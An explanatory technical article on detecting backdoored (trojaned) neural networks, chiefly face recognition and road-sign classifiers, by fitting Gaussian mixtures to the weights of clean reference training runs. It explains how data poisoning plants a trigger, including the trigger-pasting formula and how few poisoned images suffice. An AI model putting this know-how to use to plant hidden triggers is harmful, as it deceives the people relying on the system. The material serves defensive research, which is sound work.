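# Detecting backdoored neural networks by comparing their weights with those of clean training runs

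## What is a backdoored network, and why compare its weights with those of clean ones?

A backdoored neural network behaves normally on ordinary inputs but gives an output chosen by an attacker whenever its input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. The hidden behaviour is also called a trojan. The trigger can be a few bright pixels in the corner of an image, or an everyday object in front of the camera. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) presents an early example, a classifier of American road signs that handled ordinary stop signs normally but classified a stop sign with a yellow Post-it note on it as a speed-limit sign.

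A defender who doesn't know a backdoor's trigger can still look for the backdoor by examining the network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. She trains the same network several times on data she trusts, measures how much the weights vary between training runs, and checks whether the suspect network's weights fall within that variation. Unnervik and Marcel (2022) proposed this method in *An anomaly detection approach for backdoored neural networks* and tried it on face recognition, where a backdoor could let one person through a border gate as another. Unnervik's doctoral thesis (2024), *Performing and Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Face Recognition Algorithms*, extended the work.

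### Planting a backdoor with poisoned data

The most common way to plant a backdoor is data poisoning, in which the attacker adds altered examples to the training set and the network learns the backdoor through ordinary training. In Unnervik's running example, an impostor, Mrs. Balk, wants a face recognition system to identify her as Mr. Atkinson, the victim. The attacker copies Mrs. Balk's photographs, pastes a checkerboard into the lower right corner of each copy, changes the label on the copies from "Balk" to "Atkinson", and adds them to the training set. The unaltered photographs of both people stay in the set with their correct labels. A network that fits this data well will therefore recognise Mrs. Balk as herself without the checkerboard and as Mr. Atkinson with it.

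For a digital trigger the pasting step is a single formula. Let X be the original photograph, T a checkerboard as large as the photograph, and M a mask that is 1 where the trigger should show and 0 everywhere else. The poisoned photograph is then

X′ = (1 − M) ⊙ X + M ⊙ T

where ⊙ means multiplication pixel by pixel. Outside the masked corner nothing changes. Mask values between 0 and 1 would blend the trigger into the face instead of covering it.

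This is a one-to-one backdoor, since it makes the network identify one particular impostor as one particular victim. Other backdoors work for any impostor. *Fine-Pruning* (2018) describes a face recognition network that identified every wearer of a certain pair of sunglasses as the same target person. The trigger worked every time, and the network still reached 97.8% accuracy on faces without it.

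Poisoning can take very few examples. In *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) needed about 50 poisoned images in a training set of some 600,000 to make a trigger pattern succeed more than 90% of the time. Their attacker knew neither the network's architecture nor the rest of the data. Backdoor attempts can also fail. When Unnervik attempted 240 one-to-one backdoors on a face recognition network, using every ordered pair of 16 people, 94 met his criteria for success. Attempts to impersonate two of the people never worked, while attempts to impersonate three others worked 73% of the time.

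### Why a test on clean images misses it

A user who receives a trained network will naturally measure its accuracy on held-out images, but these contain no trigger, so the test never activates the backdoor. Gu and colleagues trained 90 networks to read handwritten digits, each with a backdoor that made it misread one chosen digit as another when a single pixel was lit. Their error rate on digits without the trigger was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than a clean network's, and sometimes slightly lower. On digits with the trigger, they gave the attacker's label at least 99.91% of the time.

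The backdoors in the road sign networks were slightly easier to notice. A network without a backdoor averaged 90.0% accuracy on clean signs, and three backdoored ones averaged 89.3%, 87.1% and 90.2%. A gap of three points might look suspicious to someone who knew the first figure, but a user who has paid somebody else to do the training may have nothing to compare with.

The damage is even harder to notice in face recognition, because there are so many classes. Unnervik used a dataset of more than ten thousand people and found that some attacks left the network unable to recognize the impostor or the victim in ordinary images. Overall accuracy barely changed, since one person in ten thousand has little effect on the average. He therefore counted a backdoor as successful only if four measures all reached 80%: overall accuracy, the success rate of the trigger, accuracy on the impostor without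 the trigger, and accuracy on the victim. A user can't rely on checking accuracy for the impostor and victim, because she doesn't know who they are and a careful attack would pass the check anyway.

### Layers, weights and training runs

A neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer multiplies a list of numbers a by a grid of numbers W, called a weight matrix, adds a list of offsets b, and applies a simple non-linear function φ to the result, giving φ(Wa + b). The first list holds the pixels of the image. The last list may hold one probability per class or, in many face recognition systems, may be an embedding, which the system compares with the embeddings of faces it has stored.

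The layer that Unnervik and Marcel examined has 1,792 inputs and 512 outputs, so its weight matrix has 512 rows and 1,792 columns, or about 917,000 weights. Each row contains the weights that feed one output, and each column contains the weights applied to one input. The method compares networks by their weight vectors, which can be either rows or columns.

Training starts from some initial weights, then repeatedly measures how far the network's answers are from the correct labels and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. A single weight rarely has a meaning that a person could read off, so an inspector cannot find a line like "checkerboard means Atkinson" in the file, as she might in an ordinary program.

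The final weights also depend on the random seed, the number from which a computer generates its random-looking choices, such as the initial weights and the order in which training shuffles the images. The same recipe on the same data produces different weights when the seed changes. Differences in hardware can have a similar effect. To be detected by comparing weights, a backdoor would have to affect them in a way that can be distinguished from this run-to-run variation between honest runs.

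Training a network from scratch can take weeks, so many users fine-tune instead. They take a network that somebody else has trained and continue training it on their own task, often only in its last few layers. This does not reliably remove a backdoor. Gu and colleagues took a backdoored network trained on American road signs and retrained its last layers on clean Swedish ones. The retrained network correctly classified 74.9% of clean Swedish signs but only 61.6% of signs with the trigger. In a network retrained from a clean one, the trigger lowered accuracy by less than three percentage points.

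### The defender's situation

In all this work, the defender receives a finished network without having watched its training. Gu and colleagues describe two such cases. The user either sends an architecture and a dataset to an outside trainer, who sends back weights, or downloads a trained network from a public site. The dishonest party may alter the training data, change the training settings or edit the weights directly. Unnervik adds the case where an honest trainer unknowingly uses a poisoned dataset. He also explains that asking to see the training data does little to rule out a backdoor, because a dishonest supplier can hand over the clean photographs and withhold the rest.

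Hidden triggers are not currently being seen outside laboratories, according to *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of a multi-year programme on backdoors run by the American intelligence research agency IARPA. Malicious models have turned up on public sites, but those had harmful program code in their files, a more conventional security problem. Researchers planted the backdoors in the networks used to test detectors.

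To compare weights with those of clean training runs, the defender needs:

- the suspect network's weights, since access to a service that only answers queries is not enough;
- its architecture, so that her own reference networks have matching layers;
- the training recipe, including any weights from which training started;
- a copy of the training data that she trusts;
- enough computing power to train several networks.

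Publishers of networks often disclose the architecture and name a public dataset, but Unnervik notes that they rarely disclose every training detail, such as how the learning rate changed or how they altered images. He proposes deliberately varying these unknown settings between the reference runs, which he calls induced variability. The reference networks would then cover a range of clean training recipes instead of a single guess.

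A single user who has the data, the recipe and the computing power to train clean networks is probably better off using one of them and discarding the suspect one. The method makes more sense for an auditor who has to say whether a particular network is sound, either because other people already depend on it or because the supplier's integrity is in question. Unnervik concedes that an independent researcher with few means may not be able to use the method, and presents it as an approach to "model forensics".

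The defender does not need to know anything about the attack, guess the trigger's size, shape or position, or have a poisoned photograph. She also does not need a backdoored network to learn from, unlike users of detectors trained on collections of clean and backdoored networks.

### Anomaly scores and how to judge them

Learning to detect something from normal examples alone goes by the name of one-class detection. Here the normal examples are the reference networks. The defender fits a probability distribution to their weights and uses it to give the suspect network an anomaly score, which is higher the less probable its weights are. She also picks a threshold and flags any network that scores above it. (Unnervik and Marcel use the probability itself, so that a network fails by falling below the threshold. The rule is the same, turned upside down.)

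Suppose a researcher tests such a detector on five backdoored networks and five clean ones that were not used to fit the distribution. In this invented example, the clean networks score 2, 3, 4, 5 and 8, and the backdoored networks score 6, 7, 9, 11 and 14. With a threshold of 5.5, the detector flags all five backdoored networks, a detection rate of 100%, but it also flags the clean network that scored 8, a false-alarm rate of 20%. Raising the threshold to 8.5 removes the false alarm, but the detector then misses the backdoored networks that scored 6 and 7, and the detection rate falls to 60%.

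The AUC ("area under the curve") summarizes the ranking without choosing a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen backdoored network scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. The example has 25 pairs of one backdoored and one clean network, and the backdoored network scores higher in 23 of them. In the other two, the clean network that scored 8 is paired with the backdoored networks that scored 6 and 7. The AUC is therefore 23/25, or 0.92. A detector that guessed at random would average 0.5, and 1.0 means that every backdoored network in the test scored above every clean one.

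An AUC of 1.0 means that some threshold perfectly separates the backdoored networks from the clean ones in the researcher's test, but a defender has to choose her threshold from clean scores alone. If those were 2, 3, 4, 5 and 8, she might well set the threshold just above 8 and miss two of the five backdoors.

### The hypothesis behind the method

All of this depends on one hypothesis: learning a hidden task moves a network's weights further than clean training runs differ among themselves.

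A backdoor plausibly leaves a trace in a network's weights. The user fixes the architecture, so the attacker cannot add a second network to detect the trigger, and the same weights must handle both the normal task and the backdoor. In their digit recognition networks, Gu and colleagues found first-layer filters (small grids of weights that scan the image) that appeared to respond only to the trigger. They found no such filters in their road sign networks, but a later layer contained groups of neurons that became active only when the trigger was present. In a small experiment, Unnervik fine-tuned two face recognition networks on poisoned data and found that the weights changed most in the layers near the output. This suggests where to look, but it is weaker as evidence about backdoors, because he describes no matching network fine-tuned only on clean data, and fine-tuning might change those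 layers anyway.

The trace a backdoor leaves in the weights also has to be large compared with the differences between clean runs, which depend heavily on how the networks were produced. Reese and colleagues report that in the IARPA programme, image classifiers trained from scratch with different seeds ended up with significantly different weights. When the evaluators later planted backdoors in networks that were already trained, the weights moved very little from their starting point, which in some ways made detection from weights easier. A small shift can therefore be easier to detect among clean networks with similar weights than a much larger shift among networks whose weights vary widely.

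## How much do the weights of clean networks differ from one training run to the next?

The random seed sets a network's initial weights and the order of its training data. It often also determines the random crops and flips (data augmentation) that make an image look slightly different each time. If the trainer splits her data at random into training and test sets, each run also learns from a different set of images. The graphics processor adds a little noise too, because it sums long lists of numbers in varying order and the rounding errors depend on that order.

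### How much each source contributes

Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, measured several of these sources separately. They trained a 14-layer classifier on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. For each source, they trained the network 100 times, varying only that source. The networks averaged about 90% accuracy.

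| What varied between runs | Standard deviation of accuracy (percentage points) | Test images on which two runs disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Initial weights | 0.23 | 10.7% |
| Order of the data | 0.25 | 10.6% |
| Data augmentation | 0.23 | 10.7% |
| Rounding in the graphics library | 0.22 | 10.5% |
| All of these together | 0.26 | 10.7% |
| One initial weight, by the smallest possible amount | 0.21 | 10.6% |

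Any one source of randomness produced about as much variation as all of them together, and so did changing one initial weight in its last binary digit. Training amplifies tiny differences. After three passes through the data, a network with one such altered weight had 41% accuracy and an otherwise identical network had 31%, although both finished near 90%. The amplification needs at least one hidden layer. When Summers and Dinneen made the same change to linear models, no test prediction changed. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) reports the same pattern from thousands of runs, with a standard deviation in test accuracy of 0.158% when only the initial weights varied and 0.160% when all the sources varied.

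A defender can't remove run-to-run variation by copying the supplier's random seed. *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021) found that the weights of runs on graphics processors diverged within 100 training steps, even when the seed and everything else were the same. Software can force the processor to work in a fixed order, which slows training by about 15% according to Summers and Dinneen, but this helps only if the supplier did it too.

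There are fewer measurements for data splits. *Bit-Identical Medical Deep Learning via Structured Orthogonal Initialization* (2026) gives a standard deviation of 0.012 between runs on different splits, against 0.005 between runs that differed only in the order of the data. The first figure comes from three splits and rose to 0.031 under another way of ordering the data, so it is a rough guide at best. Still, the comparison suggests that changing the data can matter more than changing the seed. In Unnervik and Marcel's face recognition experiments, each run trained on a fresh draw of 70% of the images, so two runs shared about 70% of their training images.

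All these figures describe the networks' behaviour. Coakley and Gundersen (2026), in *Measuring Deep Learning Performance*, repeated each of 186 experiments 100 times with different seeds and found that the distribution of performance was often non-Gaussian. They also cite earlier work in which hardware and software noise alone changed overall accuracy by up to 2.9% and accuracy on a single class by up to 52.4%. A clean training run could therefore produce a network that does badly on one person's face without a backdoor.

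Weights can vary far more than behaviour does, because very different weights can compute the same function.

### The same function with different weights

Take a network with two inputs, two hidden neurons and one output. It has no offsets, and its non-linear function φ replaces negative numbers with zero. Its weight matrices are

```
W₁ = [ 1   2 ]        W₂ = [ 4  −1 ]
     [ 3  −1 ]
```

For the input (1, 1), the hidden neurons give 1 + 2 = 3 and 3 − 1 = 2, so the output is 4 × 3 − 1 × 2 = 10. Now swap the two hidden neurons. Each keeps its own incoming and outgoing weights, so the rows of W₁ and the columns of W₂ trade places:

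```
W₁′ = [ 3  −1 ]       W₂′ = [ −1   4 ]
      [ 1   2 ]
```

The hidden neurons now give 2 and 3, and the output is −1 × 2 + 4 × 3 = 10. The two networks add the same two terms in a different order, so they give the same output for every input, a property called permutation symmetry.

Subtracting the swapped copy W₁′ from W₁ entry by entry gives −2, 3, 2 and −3, so the distance between the two matrices is √26, or about 5.1. A matrix of zeros would be closer to W₁, at a distance of √15, or about 3.9.

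A layer with n hidden neurons has n! equivalent orderings, a number with more than a thousand digits when n is 512. Huster, Lin and colleagues point out in *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (2024) that when the initial weights are random, no ordering is more likely than another. Two clean runs that learned exactly the same features would therefore almost certainly have them in a different order.

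Networks also have a rescaling symmetry. If the first hidden neuron's incoming weights double from (1, 2) to (2, 4), its output doubles too, and halving its outgoing weight from 4 to 2 cancels the change: 2 × 6 − 1 × 2 = 10. The same works for any positive factor. Batch normalization, which brings each neuron's output to a standard spread, cancels the factor without any change to the outgoing weights. Unnervik and Marcel examined a layer that feeds into batch normalization, so the length of a row in its weight matrix can vary with little effect on the network's output.

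Before comparing networks, Huster and colleagues divide a whole weight matrix by the standard deviation of its entries. This removes a factor common to all the matrix's neurons, but not factors that differ from neuron to neuron.

### Three ways to repair the comparison

Before training begins, the weights of networks with different random seeds are already about as far apart as unrelated vectors. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) compared the initial weights of versions of Pythia-160M, a small language model, with different seeds. The distance between them was about √2 times their length. This is expected because two random vectors with many entries are nearly at right angles, so if both have length 1, the distance between their tips is about √(1 + 1).

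Variation this large between training runs hides a small shift. If a backdoor moved the weights by 1% of their length, at right angles to both networks' weights, the distance to a network from another seed would grow from 1.41421 to 1.41425 times that length.

One way to fix this is to sort the weights. Huster and colleagues flatten each weight matrix into a list and sort it by size, so W₁ and W₁′ both become −1, 1, 2, 3. For networks trained from random starts, their detector did little better than chance without sorting and dramatically better with it. (The detector was trained on labelled clean and backdoored networks, but misplaced neurons cause the same problem for a one-class method.) However, sorting discards information about which weights belong together. A matrix with rows (1, −1) and (3, 2) gives the same sorted list, but with the same W₂ the network would output −5 instead of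 10 for the input (1, 1).

Alignment keeps each neuron's weights together. It searches for the ordering of one network's neurons that brings its weights closest to the other's, then compares the entries. The best-known procedure, Git Re-Basin by Ainsworth and colleagues, matches neurons by their weights or by their outputs on sample data. In the small example, it would swap the two neurons back and find a distance of zero.

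*The Butterfly Effect* (Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues, 2025) notes that matching real networks generally does little to reduce the distance between their weights. Matching can undo a relabelling, but it can't remove differences that arise because separate runs learn somewhat different things.

Unnervik and Marcel instead treat the weight vectors of a layer as an unordered set. The rows of W₁ and W₁′ form the same set, {(1, 2), (3, −1)}, so the swap has no effect there. But this method ignores only the order of the vectors, not the order of the entries within each one. W₂ has a single row, which the swap changes from (4, −1) to (−1, 4). Treating W₂ as a set of columns would fix this, but the same treatment would not work for W₁.

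When a deep network is trained from scratch, the neurons in its hidden layers can end up in a different order in each run. Neither the rows nor the columns of a weight matrix between two hidden layers will then match from one run to the next. Unnervik and Marcel avoid this problem because their reference networks all started from the same pretrained weights and the earlier layers never changed. Each of the 1,792 inputs to the examined layer therefore represents the same feature in every run.

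### Starting from a shared checkpoint

An experiment that Jonathan Frankle and colleagues published in 2020 examined how long two runs must share a history before they stay together. They trained one network for a while, made two copies, and finished training the copies with different data orders and augmentations. Then they measured the barrier between them, the amount by which the network gets worse along the straight line from one set of weights to the other. If θ and θ′ are the two sets of weights and ℓ is the loss (the error that training tries to reduce), Kwok and colleagues define the barrier as the largest value, for α between 0 and 1, of

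ℓ(αθ + (1 − α)θ′) − αℓ(θ) − (1 − α)ℓ(θ′)

Two networks have linear mode connectivity if there is no loss barrier on the straight line between their weights, and researchers usually describe them as being in the same valley of the loss. Copies of a network made very early in training ended up in different valleys, while those made after the first few passes through the data ended up in the same one.

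Kwok and colleagues repeated the experiment with all the randomness removed. They disturbed one copy once, then trained both copies identically. At the start of training, changing a single weight was enough to create a barrier. The same disturbances had much less effect after only 0.5% of training, and by the halfway point only a disturbance about a tenth as large as the initial weights still created a barrier. Reordering the neurons with Git Re-Basin's matching did not lower the barriers, so the copies probably computed different functions, although a better matching method might have found an ordering that lowered the barriers.

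Networks in the same valley can still disagree about many individual images. This result is therefore compatible with Summers and Dinneen's finding that accuracy varied almost as much when they introduced randomness only after 50 of 500 passes as when it was present from the start.

Fine-tuning a pretrained network resembles continuing to train a copy of a network made late in training. Kwok and colleagues found fine-tuning orders of magnitude more stable than training from random weights, though the size of the difference depended on the task. For some language models, more pretraining made fine-tuning less stable.

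*Altair-Nidhogg* (2026) reports the distances between the weights of ten networks fine-tuned from one released checkpoint. The checkpoint's weights have a length of 1,427, and any two of the networks are between 6.5 and 7.8 apart, or about half a percent of that length. Independent random starts would be about 141% of that length apart.

However, one of these networks had moved only 6.3 from the checkpoint during fine-tuning, so it was about as far from the others as from its starting point. Most of what the networks had in common came from the checkpoint. Subtracting the checkpoint's weights before comparing, as Huster and colleagues do, leaves only what each run changed. A backdoor's shift then has to stand out against distances of about 7 instead of about 2,000.

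Neurons also largely keep their positions when training starts from a shared checkpoint. Huster and colleagues found that sorting slightly harmed detection among fine-tuned networks, presumably because the positions then carried useful information. In *Backdoor Detection through Replicated Execution of Outsourced Training*, Jia, Wyllie and colleagues (2025) briefly trained several networks from identical weights and found that the distances between them were nearly the same with and without Git Re-Basin.

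In every run, Unnervik and Marcel started each weight vector in the layer from the same pretrained values. The distribution that best fitted their clean networks had one cluster for every vector, which they took as a sign that training converges to similar weights whatever the seed. But a cluster would form around each vector's starting values even if training only moved the vectors slightly. The result is good evidence that the vectors stayed near their starting points, but we can infer little from it about networks trained from different random weights.

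Fine-tuning runs that start from the same checkpoint can still change the weights in very different directions. Many people now fine-tune large networks with low-rank adapters (LoRA), which keep the original weight matrix frozen and add to it the product BA of two thin matrices. Training usually starts with random numbers in A, so the changes depend on the seed. *Scaling Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Brain Encoding* (2026) compared adapters from 15 seeds on the same frozen network. Their changes to the weights were nearly at right angles (a cosine similarity of 0.026, where 1 means the same direction), but their effects on the network's predictions had a correlation of 0.934.

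*Weight-Space Geometry of Offline Reasoning Training* (2026) reports cosines between 0.07 and 0.36 for adapters trained from two seeds, although a network halfway between the two worked about as well as either. The adapters changed a layer's outputs in almost the same main direction (cosine 0.99), but the main input direction they responded to was very different (cosine 0.07). A defender comparing the main directions of these weight changes would therefore find the two runs nearly the same by column but almost unrelated by row.

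### Choosing what to vary between the reference runs

A defender who trains her own reference networks controls how much their weights differ. Unnervik's induced variability makes this a deliberate choice. Anything she keeps the same across training runs adds nothing to the spread she measures, so a network from an honest supplier who did that part differently will look anomalous.

If all the reference networks share a random seed, the detector can flag a clean network trained with a different one. Pythia's vocabulary table, for example, has padding rows that training only shrinks. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* compared these rows early in training and at the end, and found cosines above 0.999999997, so their directions barely changed. These rows would therefore point in the same directions in every reference network with the same seed. In a clean network with another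 seed, they would be nearly at right angles to the references, and the detector would raise an alarm over weights that don't affect how the network processes ordinary text.

Most defenders would remember to vary the seed. Other settings are easier to overlook:

- **Learning rate**, the size of the steps by which training adjusts the weights. In *Weight-Space Geometry of Offline Reasoning Training*, a tenfold increase made the change in the weights about three times as long and turned it to a cosine of about 0.55 with the original. Dividing by the length would therefore not cancel the difference. Clean runs also spread further apart at a higher rate, as Jia and colleagues found.
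- **Optimizer and schedule.** Kwok and colleagues found runs more stable with larger batches of examples and a slower build-up of the learning rate, and less stable with the Adam optimizer or with weight decay, which steadily shrinks the weights. References trained with a very stable recipe may be too close together to represent a supplier who used a less stable one.
- **Number format.** *Altair-Nidhogg* used half-precision numbers, and fine-tuning left 81% of the weights in the network's embedding table exactly as they were, to the last bit. With a finer format, some of those weights might have moved slightly. A distribution fitted to weights that never move would make even a tiny movement look very improbable.
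- **Data version.** A supplier may have trained on an earlier release of a public dataset, or updated the network since. Pasini, Kim and Tonella (2026), in *Detecting Trojaned DNNs via Spectral Regression Analysis*, built their reference from repeated clean fine-tuning and used it to check updates for backdoors. Average accuracy fell from 0.95 after one update to 0.89 after several honest ones. Their detector measures neuron outputs, but drift that the references don't contain would cause the same problem for weights.

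A published recipe may not determine these details either. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* checked released Pythia models that were supposed to share their data order with the original. The first recorded update had a cosine similarity of only 0.67 with the original's, when it should have been close to 1.

Varying the training settings of the reference networks too much can make a backdoor harder to detect. Suppose a defender summarizes each network by one number, and her clean references, all trained at one learning rate, average 10.0 with a standard deviation of 0.1. She wrongly flags an honest supplier's network that was trained at a higher rate and scores 10.6, six standard deviations above the mean. She correctly flags a backdoored network that was trained at her own rate and scores 10.5. Adding references trained at the higher rate would widen the spread, so she might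 then accept both networks.

She then trains half of her references at the higher learning rate. All her references together now average 10.3 with a standard deviation of about 0.32, and both the honest network and the backdoored one are less than one standard deviation from that average. Fitting a separate cluster to each learning rate would not help her detect the backdoored network, because its value of 10.5 is only one standard deviation from the cluster around 10.6.

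The trade-off between false alarms and missed backdoors is less severe for real weight vectors, which have hundreds of dimensions, than for a single number. If a higher learning rate moves the weights in one direction and a backdoor moves them in another, the defender can widen the distribution in the first direction and lose little ability to detect changes in the second. The loss depends on how much the two directions overlap, which she can't measure without a backdoored network.

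*Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) recommends randomizing as many sources of variation as possible in order to estimate performance reliably. A defender has reason to be more selective, because each additional setting she varies requires more runs. She can hold fixed the settings she can verify and vary only those she can't. For instance, if the supplier claims to have fine-tuned only the last layers of a public checkpoint, she can check directly that the other layers match the checkpoint bit for bit.

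## How is a distribution fitted to clean weights, and how is a suspect network scored?

In Unnervik and Marcel's method, the defender splits one layer of each of her M trained reference networks into vectors and fits one probability distribution to all the vectors. She then calculates how probable the suspect network's vectors are under that distribution.

### Turning a layer into vectors

The defender first chooses a layer. Unnervik and Marcel chose the linear layer that produces the embedding, one of only two layers they had fine-tuned. In practice, a defender won't know which layers an attacker changed, so she may have to repeat the procedure for several layers. The paper gives no rule for combining the layers' scores.

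A layer's weight matrix with R rows and C columns can be split into vectors in two ways. The "forward" reading uses the C columns, one per input, as vectors with R entries each. The "backward" reading uses the R rows, one per output, as vectors with C entries each. In a convolutional layer, each filter of weights is flattened into a single vector.

Both readings are useful because a change can be concentrated in one and thinly spread in the other. A backdoor that makes the layer respond more strongly to one input can change every entry of one column but only one entry in each row. Rows and columns swap roles if the backdoor changes what one output responds to. Each reading gets its own distribution and score.

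The defender then pools the vectors from all the reference networks in one table. In the forward reading, this table has M × C rows, or 32,256 for 18 reference networks with 1,792 columns each. It doesn't record which network a vector came from or its position in the layer.

An invented example makes the remaining steps easier to follow. Suppose the layer has only three vectors and each has a single entry, so that a vector is just one number. The defender has two reference networks:

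- network A has the weights 0.8, 1.2 and 4.8;
- network B has the weights 1.2, 0.8 and 5.2.

The pool contains 0.8, 0.8, 1.2, 1.2, 4.8 and 5.2.

### Reducing the vectors with PCA

Real weight vectors have hundreds or thousands of entries. Fitting a distribution in that many dimensions is slow and takes a lot of data, so the defender first shortens the vectors with principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps only the directions in which the pool varies most.

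She subtracts the pool's mean m from every vector x and computes the covariance matrix, which records how strongly each pair of entries varies together:

Cov = (1/n) Σ (x − m)(x − m)ᵀ

Here n is the number of pooled vectors. The principal components are the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix Cov, the directions v for which Cov · v = λv. The eigenvalue λ is the variance of the pool along v. The component with the largest eigenvalue is the direction of greatest variance, and each subsequent component has the greatest variance of all directions at right angles to the earlier ones.

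The defender keeps the B components with the largest eigenvalues, puts them side by side in a matrix V, and replaces each vector x by the B numbers

z = Vᵀ(x − m)

Unnervik suggests using the smallest B for which the kept components account for 95% of the total variance. In the first face recognition experiments, this shortened the columns from 512 entries to 76 and the rows from 1,792 to 297. The defender computes m and V from the reference networks alone, and later applies the same m and V to the suspect network's vectors.

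The vectors in the small example have only one entry, so there is nothing to shorten.

### Fitting a Gaussian mixture

A Gaussian distribution in B dimensions with mean μ and covariance matrix S has the density

N(z | μ, S) = (2π)^(−B/2) · |S|^(−1/2) · exp(−d²/2), where d² = (z − μ)ᵀ S⁻¹ (z − μ)

Here |S| is the determinant of S, and d is the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far z lies from the mean in units of the spread in each direction. In one dimension, d is the number of standard deviations between z and the mean.

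A single Gaussian would describe the pool badly, because the vectors of a layer have different tasks and therefore different values. In the small example it would centre on 2.3, where there are no weights at all. A Gaussian mixture model (GMM) adds up K Gaussians, one for each cluster:

p(z) = ω₁ N(z | μ₁, S₁) + … + ω_K N(z | μ_K, S_K)

The proportions ω₁ to ω_K are positive and sum to one.

The defender doesn't know which cluster each vector belongs to, or the mean and covariance of each cluster. She estimates both with expectation maximization, which starts from a guess and alternates between two steps. One step uses the current means and covariances to work out which cluster each vector probably belongs to, and the other uses those probabilities to recompute the means and covariances.

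1. **Expectation.** For each vector zₙ and each cluster i, compute the probability that the vector belongs to the cluster: rₙᵢ = ωᵢ N(zₙ | μᵢ, Sᵢ) / p(zₙ).
2. **Maximization.** Recompute each cluster, counting every vector in proportion to rₙᵢ. With nᵢ = Σₙ rₙᵢ, the new values are ωᵢ = nᵢ/n, μᵢ = (1/nᵢ) Σₙ rₙᵢ zₙ and Sᵢ = (1/nᵢ) Σₙ rₙᵢ (zₙ − μᵢ)(zₙ − μᵢ)ᵀ.

Suppose the defender starts the small example with two equally common clusters at 0 and 6, each with a standard deviation of 1. The expectation step gives each of the four smaller weights a probability above 0.9999 of belonging to the cluster at 0, and each of the two larger weights a similarly high probability of belonging to the cluster at 6. The maximization step then moves the clusters to 1 and 5, with standard deviations of 0.2 and proportions of 2/3 and 1/3. Further rounds barely change these values.

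No round lowers the probability of the pool under the mixture, so the fit converges, but the result depends on the starting guess. With hundreds of clusters, one can end up covering two groups of vectors while two others split a single group. It therefore makes sense to fit the mixture from several starting guesses and keep the best result.

### Choosing the number of clusters

More clusters almost always fit the pool better, even when they only describe accidents of the particular reference runs. Unnervik and Marcel chose their number by the Akaike information criterion (AIC), and Unnervik's thesis adds the Bayesian information criterion (BIC). Both subtract a measure of fit from a penalty for complexity, so lower values are better:

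AIC = 2k − 2 ln L

BIC = k ln n − 2 ln L

L is the likelihood, the product of the densities of all n pooled vectors, and k is the number of values the fit can adjust. A single one-dimensional Gaussian has two, its mean and its variance. A mixture of two such Gaussians has five: two means, two variances and one proportion, since the two proportions sum to 1.

| Clusters in the small example | k | ln L | AIC | BIC |
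|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | −12.35 | 28.7 | 28.3 |
| 2 | 5 | −2.68 | 15.4 | 14.3 |

Two clusters score best under both AIC and BIC. AIC's penalty is 2 per parameter, while BIC's is the logarithm of the number of observations. For a pool of six numbers, BIC's penalty is slightly smaller than AIC's, at about 1.8. For 32,256 vectors it is 10.4, about five times AIC's. However, this calculation treats the vectors as independent observations, which overstates the amount of data because they come from only 18 training runs.

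Unnervik and Marcel settled on one cluster per vector because AIC was lowest at 1,792 clusters for the columns and 512 for the rows. They tried only twelve numbers of clusters, including the layer's dimensions, which Unnervik expected to matter, according to the thesis. The neighbouring candidates were 1,000 and 3,000 for the columns, and 200 and 1,000 for the rows. The search therefore shows that there are many clusters, but it can't distinguish 1,792 from, say, 1,500.

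A low AIC or BIC also doesn't guarantee good detection, because both measure how well the mixture describes clean weights, not how a backdoor would change them.

### Scoring a suspect network

To score the suspect, the defender cuts up its layer in the same way, shortens the vectors with the same PCA, and computes the density p(zⱼ) of each one. If the vectors were independent, the density of the whole layer would be the product of these numbers. With 1,792 vectors the product is awkward to compute. If every density were 0.5, it would be about 10⁻⁵³⁹, which ordinary computer arithmetic rounds to zero. Adding logarithms avoids this and leaves the ranking of networks unchanged:

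ln P = ln p(z₁) + ln p(z₂) + … + ln p(z_C)

This is the log-likelihood, and the anomaly score is the same number with its sign reversed.

In the small example, suppose a clean network that the defender did not use for the fit has the weights 1.1, 0.9 and 5.1, and a suspect has 1.1, 0.9 and 5.7. The clusters are so far apart that only the nearest one contributes noticeably to each density. For a weight that lies d standard deviations from the centre of its cluster,

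ln p = ln ω − ln(0.2 × √(2π)) − d²/2 = ln ω + 0.691 − d²/2

| Weight | Nearest cluster | ln ω | d | ln p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1 | −0.405 | 0.5 | 0.160 |
| 0.9 | 1 | −0.405 | 0.5 | 0.160 |
| 5.1 (clean network) | 5 | −1.099 | 0.5 | −0.533 |
| 5.7 (suspect) | 5 | −1.099 | 3.5 | −6.533 |

The clean network's log-likelihood is 0.160 + 0.160 − 0.533 = −0.21, and the suspect's is 0.160 + 0.160 − 6.533 = −6.21. The suspect's weights are therefore e⁶, or about 400, times less probable under the mixture. (Some of the logarithms are positive because a density, unlike a probability, can exceed one.)

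Unnervik and Marcel's formula for p(z) also divides the whole sum by K, the number of clusters. The proportions already sum to one, so the result doesn't integrate to one, as a density must. The error lowers every network's log-likelihood by the number of vectors times ln K. Here that is 3 × ln 2 = 2.08, so the scores become −2.29 and −8.29, which are still 6 apart. The error would matter only if someone compared scores from mixtures with different numbers of clusters or used the formula to compute AIC.

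The last step is to compare the network's log-likelihood with a threshold. Unnervik and Marcel propose setting the threshold so that it rejects a chosen share of clean networks. In the example, a threshold of −5 would accept the clean network and flag the suspect.

### What PCA can remove

PCA keeps the directions in which the pooled vectors vary most, but the pool varies for two reasons. The vectors within a network differ from one another because they have different tasks, and each vector also differs a little from run to run. When the vectors keep their positions between runs, the total variance is the sum of the two parts:

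total variance = variance between the vectors' averages + average variance of a vector between runs

In the small example this is 3.596 = 3.556 + 0.040. Run-to-run variation, which the defender wants to measure, is only 1.1% of the total. With longer vectors, a rule that keeps 95% of the variance could therefore keep the directions that distinguish one vector from another and discard most of the run-to-run variation.

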